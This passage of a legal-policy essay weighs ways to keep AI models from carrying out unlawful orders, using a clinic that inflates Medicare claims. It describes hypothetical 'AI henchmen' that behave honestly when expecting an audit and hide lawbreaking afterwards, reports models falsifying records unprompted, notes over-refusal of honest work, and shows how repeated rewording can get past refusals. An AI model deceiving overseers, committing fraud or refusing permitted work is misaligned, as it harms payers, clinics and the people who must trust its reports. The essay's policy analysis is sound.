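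A shared standard also works only if nearly every vendor follows it, because an operator needs just one vendor outside the standard whose model is good enough for the job. The 16 models Rivasseau tested came from 11 companies, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had models that always refused.

Vendors have their own reasons to keep their models refusing such requests. Most businesses do not want a model that falsifies their records, especially if an employee could get it to without the owner's knowledge. A vendor that advertised a model for inflating Medicare claims would also risk prosecution, since the False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly causes a false claim as well as the person who submits it. Compliant models are therefore more likely to come from vendors that put little effort into refusals, or that trained their models heavily to meet targets, than from vendors that set out to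 help criminals.

Commercial pressure can also make models more permissive. Customers complain when a model refuses legitimate work, as Claude did at the CDC, and a vendor that trains its model to refuse less may go further than it intended. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) treats the spread of each kind of AI agent as the result of which agents people adopt. On that view, models that refuse will last only as long as enough customers want them. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that violation rates had fallen in five product families and risen in four, so vendors' incentives have not reliably made models more law-abiding.

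For routine work such as billing, premise 5 is well supported. The clinic can test models cheaply on its own claims, several vendors sell adequate models, and some of those will probably comply. Even if every vendor made its next model stricter, the clinic could keep using an open-weight model it had already downloaded.

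## Rules that would apply whichever model is bought

A rule against retraining does little in the clinic's case because it regulates only one way of getting a model that inflates claims. A legislature could instead write rules that apply however the clinic got its model. It could set a minimum standard for all models, hold the clinic responsible for what its model does, or attach conditions to public money. It could also regulate what happens when a business replaces a model that has refused.

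### A minimum standard for all models

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal for a minimum standard. Developers would design AI agents, which carry out computer tasks for a user, to refuse illegal actions even when the user orders them. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be too harmful to their user. An AI henchman in the clinic's billing office might bill honestly while it expected an audit and inflate claims afterwards.

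The standard could cover only some laws. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which deals with injuries people can sue over, but leave the exact list open. Almost any list would include fraud, such as billing Medicare for a long visit that never took place. Other billing questions are harder, such as whether a short but complicated visit qualifies for a higher payment. In doubtful cases, the agent might predict how a court would rule, assuming that the judge is not bribed and no evidence is hidden. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that some legal questions will probably never reach a court, and they would consider letting an agent take some legal risk.

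O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about rules for government. They would require an agent to pass a test of whether it obeys the law before an agency gives it a role in which lawbreaking could threaten life or liberty. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also calls for this check before an agent receives government power. Punishment afterwards deters officials weakly, because they often have immunity from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure what rules private businesses should face, since requiring approval in advance could slow innovation and restrict personal liberty. A legislature that applied the standard to a clinic's billing model would therefore go further than they confidently recommend.

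A minimum standard would require the vendor to show that its model refuses to inflate claims before selling it to clinics. O'Keefe and colleagues note that developers are far fewer than users and can more easily afford to prove compliance in advance. The standard would also avoid the argument over whether a vendor's permissive version "removed" any refusals, because a regulator would compare each model with the standard and could ignore earlier versions.

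A model that passes a test could still give in to a persistent manager. Suppose it refuses 99% of fraudulent requests. The manager can easily reword his request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, he would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why a regulator should test repeated requests as well as single ones.

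A bigger gap is that a duty on vendors does not cover an open-weight model the clinic has already downloaded, or one that a foreign developer posts online without selling it in the United States. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore also consider duties on people who possess or use agents, and chips that run only certified agents. Small clinics would mostly rent access to large models, so a legislature could forbid hosting companies to run uncertified models for them. A clinic could still avoid that rule by running a model on its own computers.

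O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with other agents that can't prove they follow the law. Medicare could apply this idea by accepting claims only from certified software. The manager might try to get around this by having an uncertified model write the claims and telling a clerk to type them in, but the clerk could refuse.

The most serious objection to a universal standard is that models also refuse honest work. Suppose a clinic makes 10,000 billing requests, of which 50 are fraudulent, and its model refuses 99% of the fraudulent ones and 2% of the honest ones. It will refuse about 50 fraudulent requests and 199 honest ones, so four in five of its refusals will be mistakes. An honest clinic with this problem can now switch to another vendor, but if all models have to pass the same test, they may all make the same mistakes. The regulator could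 reduce the problem by also limiting how often a model may refuse honest requests and requiring it to refer doubtful ones to a person.

O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that if every agent follows the latest rulings, one trial judge with an unusual view of the law could change how all of them behave. A human workforce would react more slowly and less uniformly.

A standard based on existing law may also be too weak. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI. For example, a clerk who chooses the higher payment in every doubtful case costs Medicare little, but a model that does so for thousands of clinics could cost it a great deal, even if no court would call any of the claims false.

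### A duty on the operator

A legislature could instead put the duty on the clinic. A sample rule in *Law-Following AI* would make a person liable for knowingly using an agent that is not law-following. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite scholars who would hold the people behind an agent responsible for the harm it does, much as employers are for wrongs their employees commit at work. Under a strict version of this rule, the clinic would pay for every inflated claim its model sent, whether it had retrained the model, bought it or downloaded it.

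A strict duty would add most to the False Claims Act when nobody at the clinic knew that the claims were false. Some of the models Li and colleagues tested falsified records unprompted, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a henchman might hide its lawbreaking from its user so that the user could plausibly deny knowing about it. A manager who set an ambitious revenue target and never looked at the claims might escape liability under a rule that requires knowledge, but under strict liability the clinic would still have to pay.

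Another reason to put more responsibility on operators when they replace people with models is that a model faces no penalty for breaking the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, traces this problem partly to the law of agency, which assumes that human agents remain accountable when they break the law on someone else's behalf. A clerk who inflates claims risks prosecution, which gives her a reason of her own to refuse. When a model does the clerk's job, the law has to deter the people who supply or use it.

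An operator duty deters fraud better when the government catches more of it. If the clinic gains $50 from each inflated claim and pays $5,000 for each one caught, it profits as long as the government catches fewer than one in 100. A clerk or model that refuses to inflate claims can also stop the ones the government would miss. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties after the event are enough in high-stakes settings, because lawbreaking by AI agents may be hard to detect and its effects hard to prove, and some companies have too little money to pay.

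A clinic could exploit that last weakness by sending its billing to a small firm with few assets. If the government caught the firm, the firm could go bankrupt and the clinic could hire another. The law would therefore have to hold the clinic responsible for its contractor's model too, which would prevent a kind of outsourcing that employment law often allows.

Strict liability may seem unfair to an honest clinic, which cannot easily discover a hidden fault in a vendor's model. The vendor built the model and is better placed to fix it. A legislature could let the clinic recover its losses from the vendor, or require only reasonable care, such as testing the model before use and having someone check a sample of its claims. A reasonable-care rule is fairer, but a dishonest manager might keep records of testing and checking one model while using another to prepare the claims that nobody checks.

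An operator duty does have one large advantage over a minimum standard, because it does not require any model to refuse anything. A clinic can use a model that makes few mistaken refusals and prevent fraud by having a person review its claims.

### Conditions on public money

Governments can also set conditions for the companies they buy from or pay. Rules for companies that sell AI to federal agencies would not cover a private clinic that buys its own model, but Congress could require any clinic that bills Medicare to use a model that has passed a refusal test. A clinic could avoid this condition by leaving Medicare, but then it would have no Medicare claims to inflate. It could more easily evade the condition by showing inspectors an approved model and using another to write the claims.

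Purchasing rules can also require AI models to refuse less. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, proposed such a rule in March 2026, shortly after the Pentagon's "any lawful use" directive led to its break with Anthropic. The draft clause in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required vendors to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that a system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

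The draft probably would not have stopped a model from refusing to commit fraud, since the criminal law is not a vendor's discretionary policy. But a vendor may train its model to be more cautious than the law requires, so it is not always clear whether a refusal comes from the law or from the vendor's policy.

The next sentence of the draft added that this restriction on refusals did not require retraining or any change to the model's weights. A vendor could have complied by changing the model's instructions, turning off separate filters or supplying a more permissive version. But if the refusals came from the model's training and the vendor had no other version, it is hard to see how the vendor could have complied without retraining.

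GSA dropped both provisions from its revised draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the new version limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract and to features the vendor already sold commercially. But contractors still had to ensure that their models were truthful and did not favour "ideological dogma". Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to keep a record of when a model declined a query relevant to the government's work, in case questions about compliance came up later.

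The requirement about ideology came from the White House. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), President Trump signed an order in July 2025 against buying AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", and the Office of Management and Budget followed it in December with guidance on what vendors must document and disclose. These rules mainly concerned political slant in a model's answers, but they could also discourage refusals, because an official may see a model as biased if it declines a politically sensitive question.

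The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its ordinary purchasing regulations that remains in force until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes since June and does not report the return of the "any lawful" licence or the ban on refusals. The language about ideology is mostly gone too, and vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately.

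The final clause could support refusals because it requires a vendor to tell the government within seven days if a material change significantly weakens a model's safeguards or limits on its behaviour. But it could also be used against refusals, because the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend the model's use at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

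Open-weight models are also difficult to cover through purchasing rules, as GSA's drafts show. In March, GSA proposed banning foreign AI systems and components. Its June draft would instead have contractors "maximize" their use of American models. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, said the duties that contractors would have to pass on to open-weight developers were unworkable. A developer that has posted its weights online may not know that a contractor is using them and has little reason to sign anything.

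In the final clause, GSA exempted fully open models, whose weights, code and training data are all public, from having foreign-control requirements passed down to them. Models with only public weights were not exempted. An Nvidia executive had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". A rule about refusals could take the same approach by making the contractor who uses a downloaded model responsible for testing it.

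The strongest argument for GSA's March draft is that elected governments, rather than vendors, should decide what lawful work public agencies do. A private owner can make a similar argument. The clinic may want to claim every payment the rules allow, and it has reason to resent a vendor whose model refuses to claim some of them. But neither argument supports a right to unlawful work. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that law made by elected representatives is a more legitimate source of limits on AI than values chosen by its developers. A buyer could therefore accept a model that refuses to break the law while objecting to a vendor's additional limits.

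This compromise is harder to apply when the government disagrees with a model about what the law allows. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require agencies to use AI agents that might refuse to follow one of these interpretations. Agents that always accept the president's view would offer little protection against a president who breaks the law, but agents that follow their own interpretation would let a commercial product's reading of the law override an elected official's. Having agents follow court decisions would help where courts have ruled on the question.

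Conditions that an agency sets through its contracts are also easy to reverse. GSA proposed its ban on refusals in March and had dropped it by June. A later administration could just as quickly drop a requirement that models refuse unlawful orders, unless Congress had put it in a statute.

### Disclosure when an operator replaces a model

A legislature could leave the clinic free to replace its model but require it to report the change, as American companies must when they replace an auditor. Within a few days, the clinic would tell Medicare which model it had dropped and whether, in the past two years, that model had refused any billing instructions as unlawful. The old vendor would confirm or correct this account from its own records.

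The manager could still buy a model that inflates claims, but Medicare would have reason to look closely at the clinic's claims. In the earlier example, the clinic paid $5,000 for each false claim the government caught. If a report of past refusals raised the chance of detection from 1% to 20%, the expected penalty per false claim would rise from $50 to $1,000, compared with the $50 the clinic gains from each one.

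Existing contract terms deal with part of this. GSA's March draft required vendors to make reasonable efforts to let the government try a major new version for 30 days before they withdrew the old one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the final clause's combination of notice, early access and testing. But these terms protect the customer, and a dishonest clinic could use the trial period to check whether the new version still refused.

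O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so in tests. If published, this information could help honest clinics choose a law-abiding model, but it could also help the manager find one that breaks the law. It would be safer for vendors to give detailed results to a regulator and publish only whether each model had passed.

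A clinic could avoid the reporting rule by testing models before adopting one and choosing the most compliant, much as a company can keep a lenient auditor. It could also keep paying for the old model while moving the dishonest work to a new one, so the rule would have to cover reassigning tasks as well as ending a subscription.

The old vendor might not help much. Nobody supplies a letter for an open-weight model that the clinic runs itself, and some vendors, like Anthropic with Claude Gov, cannot see what their customers ask. A vendor that hopes to win the customer back may prefer a vague letter. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. They might be equally careful in a disclosure that officials will read.

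The number of reports would be another problem. An auditor usually gives one formal opinion a year, while a model may handle thousands of requests a week and refuse many of them by mistake. Businesses also change models often, for ordinary reasons. If every change led to a report, Medicare would receive many reports and learn little from them. The rule would be more useful if it covered only sensitive work such as public billing, and only refusals in which the model had identified a likely breach of law. Even then, someone would need to separate warnings about fraud from misunderstandings about billing codes.

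### A ban on replacing a model because it refused

The most direct answer to premise 4 is for a legislature to forbid operators to drop or pass over a model because it refuses unlawful orders, much as the law in Phelps Dodge forbade employers to turn away union members. The rule would have to cover models the clinic expects to refuse as well as those that already have. Otherwise, the manager could test models before buying one and pass over those likely to refuse.

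In the simplest case, the clinic's model refuses on Monday to inflate claims. The manager writes to a colleague that he needs a model that will do as it is told, and by Friday a new one is sending the inflated claims. A court could easily establish his motive. It would be harder to prove if he had written nothing down and chosen a replacement that was also cheaper.

Suppose the clinic prepares 20,000 claims a year and has two possible replacements. One would refuse to inflate claims and makes mistakes in 2% of honest ones. The other would comply, makes mistakes in 4% of honest claims, and costs $1,000 a year less. The manager buys the cheaper model and says he wanted to save money. It will make 400 more mistakes a year, so it saves money only if each mistake costs less than $2.50 to fix. If fixing one takes a clerk half an hour, it costs more than that, and the manager probably had another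 reason.

If the compliant model is $15,000 cheaper, the clinic comes out ahead as long as a mistake costs less than $37.50, which is quite plausible. The manager may have wanted both the savings and the inflated claims. Under a "but-for" test, the clinic would win if he would have bought the cheaper model anyway. Under a "motivating factor" test, it could lose because the expected refusals played some part in his choice. A legislature could also make the clinic prove that it would have made the same choice, as federal agencies must in some whistleblower cases. That would help the government but burden honest clinics that had found a better deal.

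Courts would have better evidence about models than they have about job applicants. They could run both models on the same claims and compare the results, whereas they cannot see how a rejected clerk would have performed. The clinic's own tests could also be useful evidence, particularly if they included requests to inflate claims. But testing the models cannot show how much the manager cared about price, accuracy or speed. Vendors also release new models so often that a business can nearly always point to one that is better in some respect, which makes the timing of a replacement weaker evidence than the timing of a dismissal.

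Someone would also have to bring the case. The model cannot sue, and the vendor may not know why it lost a customer. The government could investigate, perhaps after a tip from an employee or a report under a disclosure rule. If the clinic had already sent false claims, the government could sue over those without proving why it changed models. The ban would therefore be most useful before the first false claim, but that is also when there is the least evidence of the manager's intentions.

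Such a ban also lacks one of the main reasons for protecting workers, because replacing a software subscription does not cost a worker her wages or frighten her colleagues into silence. The remaining reason is the public's interest in preventing fraud, and a rule that penalises the fraud itself serves that interest without requiring anyone to investigate why the clinic changed vendors.

A clinic whose model keeps blocking valid claims has a good reason to replace it, but it might hesitate if an investigator could later call the replacement retaliation for those refusals. Limiting the ban to cases where the order was in fact unlawful would protect an honest clinic in the end, but the clinic might first have to spend months proving that its claims were valid.
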